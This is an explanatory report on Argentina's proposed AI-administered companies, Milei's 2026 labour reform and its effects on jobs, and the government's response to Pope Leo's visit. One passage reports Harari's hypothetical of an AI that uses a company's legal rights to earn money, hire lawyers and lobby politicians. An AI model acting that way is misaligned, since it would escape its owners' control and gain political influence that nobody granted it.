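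Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is much older than AI. In 1966, New York's highest court ruled on a case involving a man named Carlton, who owned shares in ten taxi companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance the state required. One of the cabs had injured a pedestrian, John Walkovszky. The court refused to make Carlton pay merely because his companies had so little, and left the legislature to decide whether to require more insurance.

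Automation makes such arrangements cheaper. Carlton needed drivers for his cabs, but Julia could register ten companies, give each one robot and run them all with copies of the same agent. This problem would exist without the bill, but the bill would promote Argentina as a place to form such companies and would not add compulsory insurance, the protection the New York judges had in mind.

### Yuval Noah Harari and the Dutch East India Company

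Milei and Sturzenegger defended the new companies by comparing them to the Dutch East India Company. In the Financial Times column, which Abel quotes in Spanish, they credited its founding on 20 March 1602 with giving the world the limited liability company and releasing the potential of capitalism. They called the machine and the legal entity the "double helix" of modern prosperity. On this view, AI is a new machine that needs a new kind of company.

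Abel objects that the Dutch company also took part in slavery. The argument about law has further problems. The Dutch state gave the company a monopoly on trade with Asia, which makes it an odd model for a libertarian reform. And Britain industrialised for decades mostly through partnerships whose members were liable for all the firm's debts, because Parliament did not make limited liability generally available until 1855.

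The comparison holds for big projects. Canals and railways needed money from thousands of strangers, who would hardly have invested if they could have lost their homes over one accident. Parliament granted limited liability to many British canal and railway companies individually, long before 1855. An automated company like the one Julia founded needs little outside money, so it has little in common with a railway. The comparison fits a data centre much better, but Argentine law already lets investors build one through an ordinary company.

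Gestión reported on 19 June that Harari, the Israeli author of *Sapiens*, had warned against the plan and questioned Milei's ideas. He had described the underlying fear in his 2024 book *Nexus*. Where companies count as legal persons, he argued, an AI that controlled a company could use the company's rights to earn money, hire lawyers and try to influence politics, even if no law recognised the AI itself as a person.

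The point about competition in Milei's letter addresses the fear that a few companies will grow as powerful as states. It addresses less effectively the possibility of one AI acting through many small companies. Competition disciplines a company when its owners have something to lose, but an automated company can close after a scandal and reopen under another name for the price of a registration.

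Milei could use the bill to give Harari a better reply than the one in his letter. The AI Harari describes acts for itself, while an Argentine automated company would have owners entitled to its profits and an administrator they could dismiss. If the AI started spending money on lobbying, the owners could stop it. Harari could answer that people seldom interfere with something that is making them rich. The two men therefore disagree partly about whether owners would use their control, and no country has enough experience with such companies to settle the question.

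### Expert criticism and the official defence

Experts EFE consulted in September were harsher than Harari. According to ABC Color, they called the bill a leap into the void with no precedent in the world and said it would turn Argentina into a "laboratory of artificial impunity". Abel reports that other specialists dismissed automated companies as a "delirium" and an "irresponsible and dangerous idea".

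The bill has a partial precedent. Since 2021, the US state of Wyoming has let the founders of a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) leave its management to an algorithm and still have limited liability. A national law with a category for companies run by AI agents would still be new, and such agents can do far more than the fixed code that Wyoming's legislators had in mind.

"Impunity" also needs qualifying, because the company would have to pay for the damage, the administrator could be liable for poor supervision, and the bill gives AI no immunity from criminal or consumer law. The word does fit the US$90,000 that Julia's neighbour never recovers, but the same loss could occur if a human driver working for a tiny company ruined the vines. The experts' complaint is therefore partly about limited liability in general.

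La Nación's *Las incógnitas y oportunidades alrededor de las sociedades administradas por IA* (2026), published in July, was milder and described the experts it consulted as weighing unknowns and opportunities. It called the companies "semi-autonomous", which is the most accurate short description in the Argentine press, given the administrator's duty to supervise.

Sturzenegger had told the Senate on 24 June that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Some evidence supports him. The driverless taxis of the American company Waymo have had far fewer accidents with injuries than human drivers over the same distance. But Waymo operates in California with permits and at least US$5 million in insurance or equivalent security, so although its record supports the view that AI can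 be safe, it is weak evidence about a company with US$10,000 and no outside checks.

A faulty AI agent can also affect more companies than a careless employee can. If a thousand companies use the same AI system, a single error can appear in all of them on the same day. But the developer can correct the error everywhere at once, which nobody can do with a thousand employees.

The June hearing also raised doubts about liability, state control, money laundering and employment (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The employment question belongs mainly to the argument over labour policy. The concern about laundering is understandable because a company with no office or staff could exchange payments with dozens of similar companies, and its public file would contain no accounts. The bill also stops the registries from demanding accounts except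 where the law provides for it.

The government replies that new forms of organisation already exist and would have an unclear legal status if the law ignored them. This is a reasonable argument for registering DAOs, whose members are otherwise hard to find. It is less relevant to automated companies, because anyone who wants to run a business with AI can already register an ordinary company. The tax agency and the banks would keep their own powers to ask questions, so the registries would not be the only check on money laundering.

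On 3 August a group of civil society organisations criticised the reform as part of a wider legislative package. *El Senado de remate* (2026), published by the environmental foundation FARN, argues that the new company law would obscure who really owns a business. The bill bans hidden owners, and a 2024 anti-money-laundering law provides for a national register of the people who ultimately control companies. But a company's charter has to name only its immediate owners. If a foreign company owned Surco Automatizada, Julia's neighbour would see that company's name in the public file and might never find out who controlled it.

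### Other bills with stronger safeguards

A rival bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, would still allow automated companies but add most of what the government's text leaves out. The *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* would require each such company to appoint a person living in Argentina who is responsible for the system operating lawfully. If the post stayed empty for more than 30 days, limited liability would lapse for debts arising during the vacancy, and the administrators and owners who had tolerated the vacancy would have to pay those debts personally.

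Companies above a certain size or level of risk would have to insure against damage caused by their AI. All companies covered by the bill would have to keep records that allow an authority or a court to reconstruct important automated decisions. They would also have to identify anyone who directly or indirectly holds more than 10% of the capital or votes.

Under these rules, Julia's neighbour would probably have had the robot's records, and might have had an insurer to pay the US$100,000. The insurance is uncertain because the bill exempts small ventures, and Surco Automatizada is small. A threshold based only on turnover would exempt the companies least able to pay, so the regulation would also have to consider how dangerous the activity is.

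This rival bill does not require AI to be licensed in advance either. It expressly gives later control priority over prior authorisation, so Milei's objection to ex ante rules does not apply to most of it. The insurance requirement would apply to some companies before any accident, but it would leave the technical decisions to them and to insurers, who have a financial reason to judge the risk well. A separate proposal, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Ley de Responsabilidad Civil por Daños de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, would create civil liability rules for harm caused by any AI system, whether or not an automated company used it.

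### Progress through Congress

The Senate's General Legislation committee began debating the bill on 24 June. Nadia Márquez, a senator from Milei's party, chairs the committee, according to ANR's *El Senado debate la reforma de sociedades para crear empresas* (2026). Sturzenegger presented the bill with two other speakers, Paula Taddei Farfán and Alejandro Ramírez, and the committee planned to continue the debate the following week.

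The bill then stalled. On 11 August, Ybarra's *Senado* (2026) reported that the government's senators had taken it "out of the freezer" despite criticism of Sturzenegger's initiatives. La Prensa's *Senado* (2026) described opposing views on automated companies and DAOs that day. In mid-August, La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) covered a later session at which specialists were still divided.

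Some of the resistance is about provincial powers rather than AI. On 20 August the senate of the province of Corrientes asked the province's national senators to have parts of the bill changed or removed. Senado de Corrientes' *Resolución Nº 14* objects to articles that would give national bodies powers over company registration, impose procedures and deadlines on provincial registries, and make them send information to a national register. Provinces run these registries themselves under the constitution. This objection could matter more than the criticism from Harari or EFE's experts, because Milei's party lacks a majority in the national Senate and needs allies who listen to their provinces.

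The government could make concessions on the registries without changing article 14. It could also accept compulsory insurance or record-keeping from the rival bill and still claim to have created the new type of company. Removing the automated company would be harder for Milei, who has promoted it abroad under his own name.

The bill was still in committee on 2 October, according to Abel. The committee still has to issue a report, after which the full Senate and then the Chamber of Deputies have to approve the text. If the deputies amend it, it returns to the Senate.

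The ordinary sessions of Congress ended on 30 November. A bill still pending then can advance before 1 March 2027 only if the president extends the sessions or puts the bill on the agenda of an extraordinary session. It lapses if neither chamber approves it by the end of the 2027 parliamentary year, which includes a presidential election.

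## Labour policy and jobs under Milei

The company bill is still in committee, but the government's labour reform has been law since March 2026. The reform changes what employers owe dismissed workers, how they can arrange working hours, and how unions bargain and strike. Argentina has no general AI statute, so an employee who loses a job to an AI agent depends mainly on labour law for protection.

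### How the reform passed and what the courts suspended

Milei's labour reform is Law 27.802, the Labour Modernisation Law. The version the Senate first approved, *Ley de Modernización Laboral* (Senado de la Nación, 2026), dates from 11 February. The Chamber of Deputies amended it, and the Senate passed the amended version on 27 February. Milei promulgated the law on 6 March through Decree 137/2026. El Cronista's *El Gobierno promulgó la reforma laboral* (2026) ranked it among his party's main achievements in the new Congress.

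Argentina's labour modernisation law has 218 articles. According to Microjuris' guide for lawyers, *Guia practica y sistematica de la reforma laboral* (2026), 105 articles amend older laws and 23 repeal them. Accountants in Salta province call the law the deepest labour reform in decades (Consejo Salta, *Info. Gral. Reforma Laboral*). The economists Beccaria and Maurizio treat it as a continuation of earlier measures (*Ley de Modernización Laboral. Un análisis pormenorizado de sus componentes principales*, 2026). One of these, a 2024 law, had already lengthened trial periods and abolished the fines employers owed to workers they had failed to register.

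The General Confederation of Labour (CGT), the main union federation, asked the courts to stop the reform. On 30 March Judge Horacio Ojeda suspended 82 articles of the law. Punto Biz's *Reforma laboral* (2026) reported that two appeal judges put his order on hold in April, and El Cronista's *Reforma laboral vigente* (2026) described the law as fully in force again. According to Save's *Revés para la CGT* (2026), the refusal to suspend the law was final by July, although the dispute over whether it is constitutional continued.

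Judges have since acted against smaller parts of the labour reform. La Nación's *La Justicia declaró inconstitucional un artículo clave de la reforma laboral* (2026) reported in August that a panel of the labour appeals court had declared article 55 unconstitutional, and that other labour judges disagreed. Article 55 covers lawsuits already under way when the law took effect. It allows an award to fall to 67% of what the worker would get under the law's general formula, which adds inflation and 3% a year to the debt. M24Digital's *Revés judicial para la reforma laboral* (2026) reports that the ruling applies only to one worker, who was dismissed in 2022.

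In October the federal judge Martín Cormick suspended articles 10 and 56 of the labour reform for up to three months, according to M24Digital's *La Justicia suspendió dos artículos clave de la reforma laboral* (2026). Article 10 could make workers and their lawyers pay the costs of a grossly inflated claim. Article 56 lets employers who lose in court pay in instalments, over six months for large companies and twelve for small ones.

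None of these later rulings touches the main rules on dismissal pay, hours, bargaining or strikes. Still, in *La reforma laboral entra en una nueva etapa*, Grispo (2026) advises companies not to rely on the law's text alone. Congress could also reverse the law. A bill before the Cámara de Diputados (2026) would restore labour law as it stood on 8 July 2024, before the government's first big reform took effect.

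### Dismissal pay before and after the reform

A private employer in Argentina can generally dismiss a worker without giving a reason if it pays compensation. Article 51 of the Boletín Oficial's *Ley de Modernización Laboral* keeps the basic formula of one month's pay for each year of service, with a remainder of more than three months counted as a full year.

Suppose Elena has handled claims at an insurance company for ten years and earns 1.5 million pesos a month, about US$1,000. The company gives her work to an AI agent and dismisses her. She would receive the same severance before or after the reform, 15 million pesos. Under both laws the company also owes her two months' notice or the equivalent pay, because she has worked there for more than five years.

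Elena could lose money if her pay is less regular. Argentine employees receive an extra month's wages each year, which the new law leaves out of the calculation. Courts in the capital already left it out, but some provincial courts added a twelfth of it to the monthly figure, which would have given her 16.25 million pesos.

The law also averages overtime and commission over six months, or over a year if that favours the worker. If Elena's overtime averaged 150,000 pesos a month but reached 400,000 in her best month, a court that used the best month would previously have awarded her 19 million pesos, and she would now get 16.5 million.

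For high earners, the monthly pay used to calculate severance can't exceed three times the average wage in their collective agreement. But the cap can't reduce it below 67% of their actual pay, a floor the Supreme Court had already set in 2004.

Journalists lose much more because the reform repeals their 1946 statute from 1 January 2027. The statute added six months' pay to ordinary severance. A journalist dismissed after ten years would then receive ten months' pay instead of sixteen, and AI can already do much of the routine writing in journalism.

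Article 51 also makes dismissal pay the only compensation available, unless the employer committed a crime. Previously, a worker could also seek damages for a humiliating dismissal, for example. A 2024 rule still adds 50% to 100% to dismissal pay if the worker proves discrimination. But if the company's software had selected Elena for dismissal because it processed her productivity figures incorrectly, she would probably get nothing extra.

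An older rule halves dismissal pay when a company has to cut staff because of a lack of work it didn't cause. Courts apply the rule narrowly, and an employer that chooses to automate would have difficulty using it.

### The severance funds

Employers used to pay for dismissals when they happened. The reform requires most private employers to save for this cost in advance through a Labour Assistance Fund (FAL, in its Spanish initials). Large companies pay in 1% of wages each month and smaller ones 2.5%, and a financial firm invests the money. The state cuts the employer's social security contributions by the same percentage, so the pension system bears much of the cost.

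Radio Cataratas' *El Gobierno postergó a diciembre los fondos de asistencia laboral* (2026) reports that the government delayed the start of the labour assistance funds from November to December and doubled the waiting period from six monthly contributions to twelve. The funds began on 1 December 2026, and employers can use them from January 2028, according to InfoRegión's *Entró en vigencia el Fondo de Asistencia Laboral* (2026). Until then the funds do not affect dismissals, and even afterwards an employer whose account runs short still owes the full severance.

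The contributions are small compared with what employers may owe. A large insurer would pay in 15,000 pesos a month for Elena, or about 1.95 million over ten years, including contributions on the extra month's wage each year. That is 13% of the 15 million she is due, leaving aside investment returns and pay rises. On average, the account could pay for dismissing about one employee in eight. That would cover ordinary turnover, but a company that automated half its staff at once would have to find most of the money elsewhere.

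The account belongs to the employer, so Elena would get nothing from it if she resigned. In construction, Argentine employers already pay into a fund that workers collect whenever they leave, even by choice. Under article 72 of the new law, an employer that has had no registered workers for six months gets the account's remaining balance back, unless a lawsuit is pending. A company that replaced all its staff with AI could therefore recover whatever was left after paying them.

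### Working hours, bargaining and strikes

Argentine law ordinarily limits work to 8 hours a day and 48 a week. Article 43 now lets collective agreements calculate the maximum as an average, provided workers get at least 12 hours' rest between working days and 35 hours' rest each week. A worker and an employer can also agree in writing on an "hours bank". For example, a supermarket whose software predicts a busy Friday could schedule a cashier for ten hours that day and six on Monday without paying overtime. Workers who fear dismissal may find it hard to refuse such an agreement.

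Unions in Argentina mostly negotiate for whole industries. Under article 136, a company agreement now takes precedence over an industry agreement, even if its terms are worse for workers. If the banking union won a promise of retraining for everyone in the sector, a single bank could still negotiate a weaker promise with the union representing its staff. Company agreements could help employers adapt retraining to their own technology. But employees whose work can already be automated have little bargaining power on their own, and an industry agreement would have let them negotiate together with other workers.

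The reform also limits strikes. Unions must keep 75% of normal service running in essential activities, including schools, hospitals, telecommunications and waste collection. The minimum is 50% for a long second list of activities that includes banks, food production, hotels and online commerce. Unions must also give five days' notice of a strike after compulsory conciliation ends. Bank staff could still strike over a plan to replace them, but they would have to keep half of the bank's normal service running.

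### Trial periods, self-employment and platforms

Elena would have to build up her protection again in her next job. The reform leaves the general trial period at six months, which collective agreements can extend to eight months or a year in smaller firms. Her employer can dismiss her without compensation during this period, and now also without notice. The trial period is eight months for agricultural workers and six months for domestic workers.

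Employers do get an incentive to hire some workers. For those hired before May 2027, they pay social security contributions of 5% of wages for four years instead of about 18% to 20%, plus the separate health insurance contribution. But Elena had a registered job in December 2025, so a new employer would qualify only after she had been unemployed for six months, or if she had registered as self-employed. The rule helps the long-term unemployed but gives companies no reason to hire her quickly.

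Unemployment benefit normally lasts up to a year and can't exceed the minimum wage, so it replaces only a fraction of a higher earner's salary. The reform extends the benefit to people who leave by mutual agreement, such as those who accept a buyout.

Elena might also return to the insurer as a freelancer who checks the AI agent's decisions. Argentine courts normally presume that someone who provides services under another's direction is an employee. Article 13 removes this presumption when the worker issues invoices. Elena could still claim that she was an employee, but she would have to prove it.

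Drivers and couriers who work through apps now have their own legal rules, outside employment law. They can choose their hours and reject orders, but they get no dismissal pay or paid holidays. They have a right to accident insurance, but the law lets the parties agree on who pays for it.

### AI, retraining and automated management

None of the law's articles mentions artificial intelligence. The closest provisions are the rules for app workers. A platform must tell its workers in clear language how it groups them, as far as trade secrets allow, and must explain why it has suspended anyone's access. The worker can also reply and speak to a human operator. These rules limit automated management and resemble the right to contest decisions that Leo asked for in his encyclical. However, article 124 gives the operators a strictly auxiliary role, so the person who explains a suspension may have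 no power to lift it.

Ordinary employees get no equivalent right. Article 23 lets employers change how people work, which could include giving them an automated supervisor, unless the change alters essential terms of the contract or causes material harm. The previous version also covered moral harm and let workers ask a court to restore their old conditions. Now an employee who objects successfully can only treat the change as a dismissal and leave with compensation.

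The reform also repeals the 2020 remote work law from January 2027. That law prohibits surveillance software that violates remote workers' privacy and gives unions a role in overseeing monitoring systems. General privacy law will still apply, but it is less specific.

The most important change for automation is the one-line Article 26, which repeals a chapter on vocational training that Congress added to the employment contract law in 1995. The chapter required employers to provide training, gave workers some hours for courses, and let the union ask a company that introduced new technology to train employees for it. The reform keeps the chapter's opening statement that training is a fundamental right but drops these provisions. Elena's union has therefore lost a legal basis for asking that she be trained to supervise the AI agent instead of being replaced by it.

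In company-level bargaining, employers must still share information about planned technological changes and training. A 1991 employment law also requires a special procedure before large-scale dismissals for economic or technological reasons, starting at 15% of staff in companies with fewer than 400 employees and 5% in those with more than 1,000. The employer must discuss retraining and redeployment but doesn't have to agree to either.

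The reform does create a state training programme, mainly for people who left school without basic skills. It offers reading, mathematics, digital literacy and initial training for a trade. These courses could help many informal workers, but they would teach Elena little she doesn't already know.

### The employment record

Estimates of the jobs lost under Milei range from about 235,000 to 465,811, largely because they cover different workers and periods.

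The best official measure of private employment counts employees whose companies pay into the pension system for them. La Arena's *Desde que asumió Milei se perdieron más de 241 mil empleos privados* (2026) puts the seasonally adjusted figure for May 2026 at 6,131,500, down 241,200 (3.78%) since Milei took office. By June the loss since November 2023 had reached 246,300, including 46,000 in six months, according to a report by the consultancy Invecq cited in iProfesional's *El empleo privado perdió 46.000 puestos y ya acumula 246.300 menos* (2026). June's fall was the thirteenth monthly fall in a row, according to El Destape's *Desde que asumió Milei se perdieron 246.000 empleos privados* (2026).

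Página 12's *Desde que asumió Milei, se perdieron más de 370 mil puestos* (2026) reports that Argentina lost another 13,808 private jobs in July, bringing the total to about 260,000. The headline figure of more than 370,000 covers all registered jobs, including those of public employees and domestic workers.

The Centro de Economía Política Argentina (CEPA), a research centre critical of the government, has counted 465,811 registered private jobs lost under Milei, a figure that is hard to reconcile with the official series. Primera Fuente's *En 28 meses se perdieron más de 341.000 empleos registrados* (2026) gives CEPA's earlier count for November 2023 to April 2026. CEPA took that count from the workplace accident insurance regulator's records, which cover both public and private employers.

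CEPA's earlier and later counts differ by almost 125,000 jobs, all of which Argentina would have had to lose after April. The official private series fell by about 25,000 between April and July, so CEPA may have changed what it counts. The official figure of about 260,000 is safer to use for private employees alone.

Unemployment has risen less than these losses might suggest. The rate was 5.7% at the end of 2023, 7.9% in early 2025 and 6.6% in the third quarter of 2025, according to the national statistics institute, INDEC, which surveys only the main cities. INDEC counts people as unemployed if they have no work, are available for work and are looking for it. Someone who loses a bank job and starts delivering food counts as employed, so the rate misses much of the deterioration.

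The share of employees without pension contributions, a measure of informal work, rose from about 36% when Milei took office to nearly 38% in mid-2025. Including informal self-employment, INDEC put informality at roughly 43% of all workers. Política Argentina's *Menos ingresos y más despidos en vísperas de San Cayetano* (August 2026) reported that informality was increasing. La Arena also describes a shift towards self-employment and platform work.

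Government officials emphasise total employment, which includes self-employed and informal workers and has held up better than registered employment. They also blame the old labour law for discouraging registered jobs long before 2023, and told El Cronista (*Jornada laboral extendida*, 2026) that the reform would improve registration. The official series partly supports them, since registered employment was already weak in May 2022. La Arena reports 6,140,900 private employees for that month, close to the level four years later. But the number grew by about 230,000 between May 2022 and November 2023, and all of that growth has since been lost.

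It is too early to judge whether the reform creates jobs. The decline in jobs began before the reform passed, and the courts suspended much of it for several weeks. Figures to July show no recovery, and Invecq saw little chance of one in 2026.

### How much of this has to do with AI

No study so far attributes Argentina's job losses since 2023 to AI. The timing and sectors of the losses suggest mostly other causes. Construction employment fell sharply in early 2024, after Milei halted most public works and a large devaluation reduced what people could buy. Economists also blame weak consumer spending and imports that became cheaper as the government opened trade and the peso strengthened. El Destape reports that industry and commerce account for much of the later decline. A business group quoted in El retrato de Hoy's *Se perdieron 235.000 empleos privados* (2026) links the losses to company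 closures and falling retail sales.

AI would probably have caused a different pattern of job losses, starting in call centres, administration, finance and software. Some of those losses may already have happened, but when a company leaves a clerk's post empty because software does the work, nobody records AI as the reason. Job losses from closed shops and unfinished roads, however, can be explained without AI.

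In 2016 the World Bank estimated that 65% of Argentine jobs could technically be automated. It applied earlier estimates for whole occupations in the United States to other countries. This method tends to overestimate how many jobs could be automated, because most occupations mix tasks that machines can do with tasks they can't.

In 2024 Paweł Gmyrek, Hernán Winkler and Santiago Garganta estimated how generative AI could affect jobs in Latin America, in a study for the International Labour Organization and the World Bank. They combined household surveys from across the region with existing scores, produced by the AI model GPT-4, for how well generative AI could perform each task in an occupation. They found that generative AI could affect 26% to 38% of jobs in some way. It could raise productivity in 8% to 14% of jobs and fully automate 2% to 5%.

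If the last range held for Argentina's registered private employees, it would mean roughly 120,000 to 310,000 jobs. The true figure could well be higher, because the study found more exposure in formal, urban and better-paid work, and AI agents can now complete long tasks that GPT-4 could not. AI may therefore threaten the workers with the most legal protection before it affects the *cartoneros* who spoke to the Pope.

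Exposure doesn't mean that companies have adopted the technology, and Argentine evidence on adoption is old. In 2019, the Inter-American Development Bank, the think tank CIPPEC and the Argentine Industrial Union published a survey of about 300 manufacturers, which found that only around 6% were close to the technological frontier. The survey preceded ChatGPT and covered factories, so it is weak evidence about an insurance office in 2026. It does suggest that Argentine companies can be slow to invest in new technology, but they may move faster this time because subscribing to an AI agent costs far less than installing robots.

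### Flexibility and protection

The economic case for flexible labour law is that high dismissal costs also discourage hiring. A small company unsure of next year's sales may decide not to take on an employee who would be expensive to dismiss. In 1993 the Argentine economist Hugo Hopenhayn and his American colleague Richard Rogerson used US data to model a dismissal tax equal to a year's wages. Employment fell by about 2.5% in the model, and productivity also fell because workers stayed in companies that no longer needed them.

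That second effect matters if AI makes some companies shrink and others grow, because the country gains when people can move between them quickly. Argentina's formula discourages such moves, since Elena would give up 15 million pesos if she resigned to join a growing company. A fund she could take with her, like the one in construction, would remove that obstacle, but the FAL doesn't because the money stays with her employer.

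The reform makes dismissal costs more predictable and helps employers finance them, but it barely reduces what employers owe many workers. It is therefore less flexible than its supporters and critics tend to suggest.

Critics worry about what happens to people after they lose a job. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the 1980s still earned about 25% less several years later than they would have otherwise. This was because much of their skill was specific to one company or trade. Ten months' pay would not make up for a loss of that size, and Argentines who move into informal work can also lose their pension contributions.

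Denmark is the usual example of combining flexibility with protection. Employers there can dismiss people fairly easily, but unemployment insurance can replace up to 90% of low wages for two years, and the state pays for extensive training. Argentina can't easily afford this, especially when so many workers don't contribute to social security. But a benefit no higher than the minimum wage leaves Elena little time to retrain.

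Olivier Blanchard and Jean Tirole have argued that employers should bear the cost their dismissals impose on the unemployment system, so that they consider it before dismissing anyone. The FAL instead shifts some of the cost of dismissals from employers to social security. A company comparing Elena's salary with the price of an AI agent would then ignore part of what her dismissal costs everyone else.

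Congress could correct some of this by letting workers keep their share of the severance fund when they change jobs, or by restoring unions' right to ask for training when a company introduces new technology.

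## How the government and Argentine commentators responded to the visit

The government received Leo warmly, denied that he had criticised it, and then went back to attacking social justice. By early December no minister appears to have answered him publicly on AI. Argentine newspapers also wrote mostly about his economic message, and Martínez and Lejtman were unusual in comparing Leo's and Milei's views on AI.

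### The reception and the private meeting

Milei was waiting at the airport when Leo landed on 8 November. According to the programme in Perfil's *Media hora a solas, regalos y fuerte custodia* (2026), Leo was scheduled to go from there to the monument to the independence leader José de San Martín, and then to the Casa Rosada. Milei gave him a silver and gold medallion with the Argentine coat of arms on one side and the Vatican's on the other.

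That evening both men spoke at the Palacio Libertad, a cultural centre, to an audience that included provincial governors, the cabinet and members of Congress. The government had arranged a *cadena nacional*, a broadcast that radio and television stations must carry, which gave Leo's remarks on wages and pensions the largest audience the government could provide.

Several newspapers reported that Leo and Milei met alone, but Karina Milei, the president's sister and general secretary of the presidency, was also there. *Milei recibió al Papa en la Casa Rosada* (Rossi, 2026) called it a courtesy meeting. Milei made it sound more substantial, telling a television channel that they had discussed the moral foundations of politics, the role of Scripture in decisions, and natural law, according to La Prensa's *La trastienda del encuentro a solas entre el Presidente y Su Santidad* (2026). He called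 it a "superlative interaction".

On 17 November, after the tour, Leo gave his own account of the conversation. El Ágora Digital's *León XIV le pidió a Milei que atienda "a los más necesitados"* (2026) reported that he had asked Milei to attend to the people most in need. Leo also said they had talked about "some difficulties" the country was going through. The two accounts are compatible, since a conversation about the moral basis of politics can easily turn to poverty. As quoted in newspapers, neither account mentions AI.

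La Prensa reports that cabinet chief Diego Santilli, foreign minister Pablo Quirno and human capital minister Sandra Pettovello held a separate meeting with Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state. Quirno's ministry is responsible for relations with the churches and Pettovello's for labour, so they were the natural people to discuss automation and jobs with the Vatican, but La Prensa doesn't report what they talked about.

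Milei saw Leo off on 11 November. The provincial newspaper El Ancasti wrote in *Javier Milei no esperó ni una semana* that he feigned tears as he did so. It is impossible to check whether the tears were sincere, and the remark is better evidence of the newspaper's opinion of Milei than of what he thought of Leo.

### "The message is for everyone"

According to *El Papa habló de economía, salarios y jubilados ante Milei* (Obarrio, 2026), people close to the president and his sister called Leo's first speech "even-handed" and "very good". They drew attention to the Pope's position on abortion, which Milei has called murder. This was a sensible choice for a government that wanted to show common ground with Leo.

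The UCA speech the next day made that harder. Obarrio (2026), in *El Gobierno lamenta que "todos interpretan que el Papa le habla*, reported the government's complaint that everybody thought the Pope was talking to Milei when "the message is for everyone". Milei had asked people not to politicise the visit. But officials conceded that Leo's statements affected libertarian arguments and thought the opposition would inevitably use them.

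Rossi (2026), in *El Gobierno toma nota de los mensajes del Papa*, similarly found all the factions in the Casa Rosada repeating that Leo had been "faithful to the Gospel" and dismissing as a "petty interpretation" the idea that he was reprimanding Milei. The government also judged the visit a great success, according to San Juan 8's *El Gobierno negó que los discursos del papa León XIV contengan críticas* (2026). Minuto Uno's *El Gobierno no se hace cargo del mensaje del papa León XIV*, a hostile report, described commentators close to the government giving the same answers as its leaders.

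On 17 November Quirno wrote on X that the Pope's message was "above all, pastoral". He said nobody should reduce it to self-interested interpretations or use it for political gain. The post included a clip from a press conference in which Leo said his speech had not been political and was based on *Magnifica Humanitas*, according to El Destape's *Desesperado, el Gobierno se desmarca de las críticas del Papa a Milei* (2026).

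The government can reasonably argue that Leo's speech at UCA did not side with the opposition. He didn't name Milei, and he had already spoken about poverty, loneliness and vulnerability in Uruguay, which has a different government. Much of what he told Argentine employers repeated his message to them a year earlier. He also made demands of the unions and asked both political camps to stop defining themselves against each other.

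A pope can stay out of party politics and still contradict a government's policies. Leo said he had based his speech on an encyclical that is in favour of legal rules on AI and against the view that societies can rely on the market alone. Quirno cited this remark as evidence that Leo had not attacked the government, but the encyclical conflicts with much of the government's programme. "The message is for everyone" is true but a weak defence, because a request that all politicians put employment first would fall most heavily on those in office.

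### The label "Peronist Pope"

The presidential spokesman, Adrián Ravier, gave the fullest defence on 11 November. Minuto Uno's *El Gobierno rechazó la etiqueta de "Papa peronista"* quotes him objecting to media talk of a "Peronist Pope" and to claims that Catholic social teaching is compatible with socialist ideas. He saw "no contradiction" between Christian principles and the market economy, and pointed to the many Catholic academics who defend private property and limited government.

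Juan Perón, who founded the Peronist movement in the 1940s, made social justice its central promise and presented it as a Christian doctrine. The main Peronist party, the Partido Justicialista, takes its official name from the phrase. When a pope praises social justice and unions in Buenos Aires, many Argentines associate his words with Peronism, although the Church used the term "social justice" before Perón entered politics. Ravier was right to object to that confusion.

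Ravier was also right about socialism, which Leo XIII rejected in 1891. Forty years later, Pius XI wrote that nobody could be both a good Catholic and a true socialist. Ravier is an economist of the Austrian school and belongs to a tradition of Catholic free-market thinkers, some of whom trace their ideas to sixteenth-century Spanish theologians.

Ravier's answer on the market economy covers only half of what the Church teaches. In his 1991 encyclical *Centesimus Annus*, John Paul II approved of capitalism if the word meant an economy that recognises the positive role of business, markets and private property. He did not approve if it meant economic freedom that is not "circumscribed within a strong juridical framework" serving human freedom as a whole. A Catholic can therefore favour the market, as Ravier says, and still think Milei's promise never to regulate AI in advance goes too far.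 Ravier answers the people who call Leo a socialist, but not Leo's call for AI regulation.

### Milei's attack on social justice

Milei returned to the subject on 18 November, when the Universidad de Belgrano, where he had studied and taught economics, gave him an honorary doctorate. "The idea of social justice sinks us," he said, and he also blamed the idea of living off other people and the habit of punishing the culture of work. La Arena's *Se fue León XIV y Milei volvió a la carga* (2026) presented the speech as a renewed attack a week after the Pope's departure. iProfesional's *La justicia social nos hunde* (2026) reported that earlier on the day of the speech, Leo had spoken about a just and supportive society at his first general audience since returning to Rome.

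Milei argues that redistribution requires the state to treat people unequally before the law, and that it discourages saving and therefore investment. The first claim resembles Friedrich Hayek's argument in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976). Hayek argued that equal rules produce unequal incomes because people differ in talent, effort and luck. A government that wants more equal incomes therefore has to apply different rules to different people, which Hayek thought would gradually destroy the rule of law.

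The objection is serious when officials decide case by case who gets what. It is weaker against a tax scale or a pension that applies to everybody in the same situation. It also counts against some of Milei's own policies. RIGI, his investment scheme, taxes the profits of approved projects at 25%, while an equally profitable company outside it can pay up to 35%. A tax break for companies that use AI agents would favour them over competitors that employ people. Milei would probably say he wants to lower taxes for everyone and is starting where he can, but until he lowers them for everyone, companies are treated unequally.

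The evidence on investment is mixed. High taxes on capital can drive it away, as has often happened in Argentina. But in 2014 the IMF economists Jonathan Ostry, Andrew Berg and Charalambos Tsangarides compared many countries and found that redistribution generally did little harm to growth, except perhaps when it was very extensive. Spending on schools or health can make workers more productive even if the taxes that pay for it discourage some saving.

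Milei and Leo both prefer work to permanent assistance. La Arena reports that Milei claimed Argentines used to ask for welfare payments and now ask for jobs. At UCA, Leo praised people who organise themselves without waiting for the state. But registered private employment has fallen in Argentina, and the two men disagree about what the state should do when people can't find jobs.

### The lack of an official answer on AI

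Ravier, Quirno and the officials who spoke to journalists defended the government on the economy and its relations with the Church. In their published remarks, they did not respond to Leo's warning about AI and deregulated automation. Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, does not appear to have replied to Leo either.

Milei came closest to replying to Leo on 12 November, when he told entrepreneurs at the Endeavor gala that technological progress doesn't destroy work. Leo had warned about automation three days earlier. Milei did not mention the Pope, as Perfil noted in its headline, and he had been making much the same argument since June, so he would probably have given the speech even without the visit.

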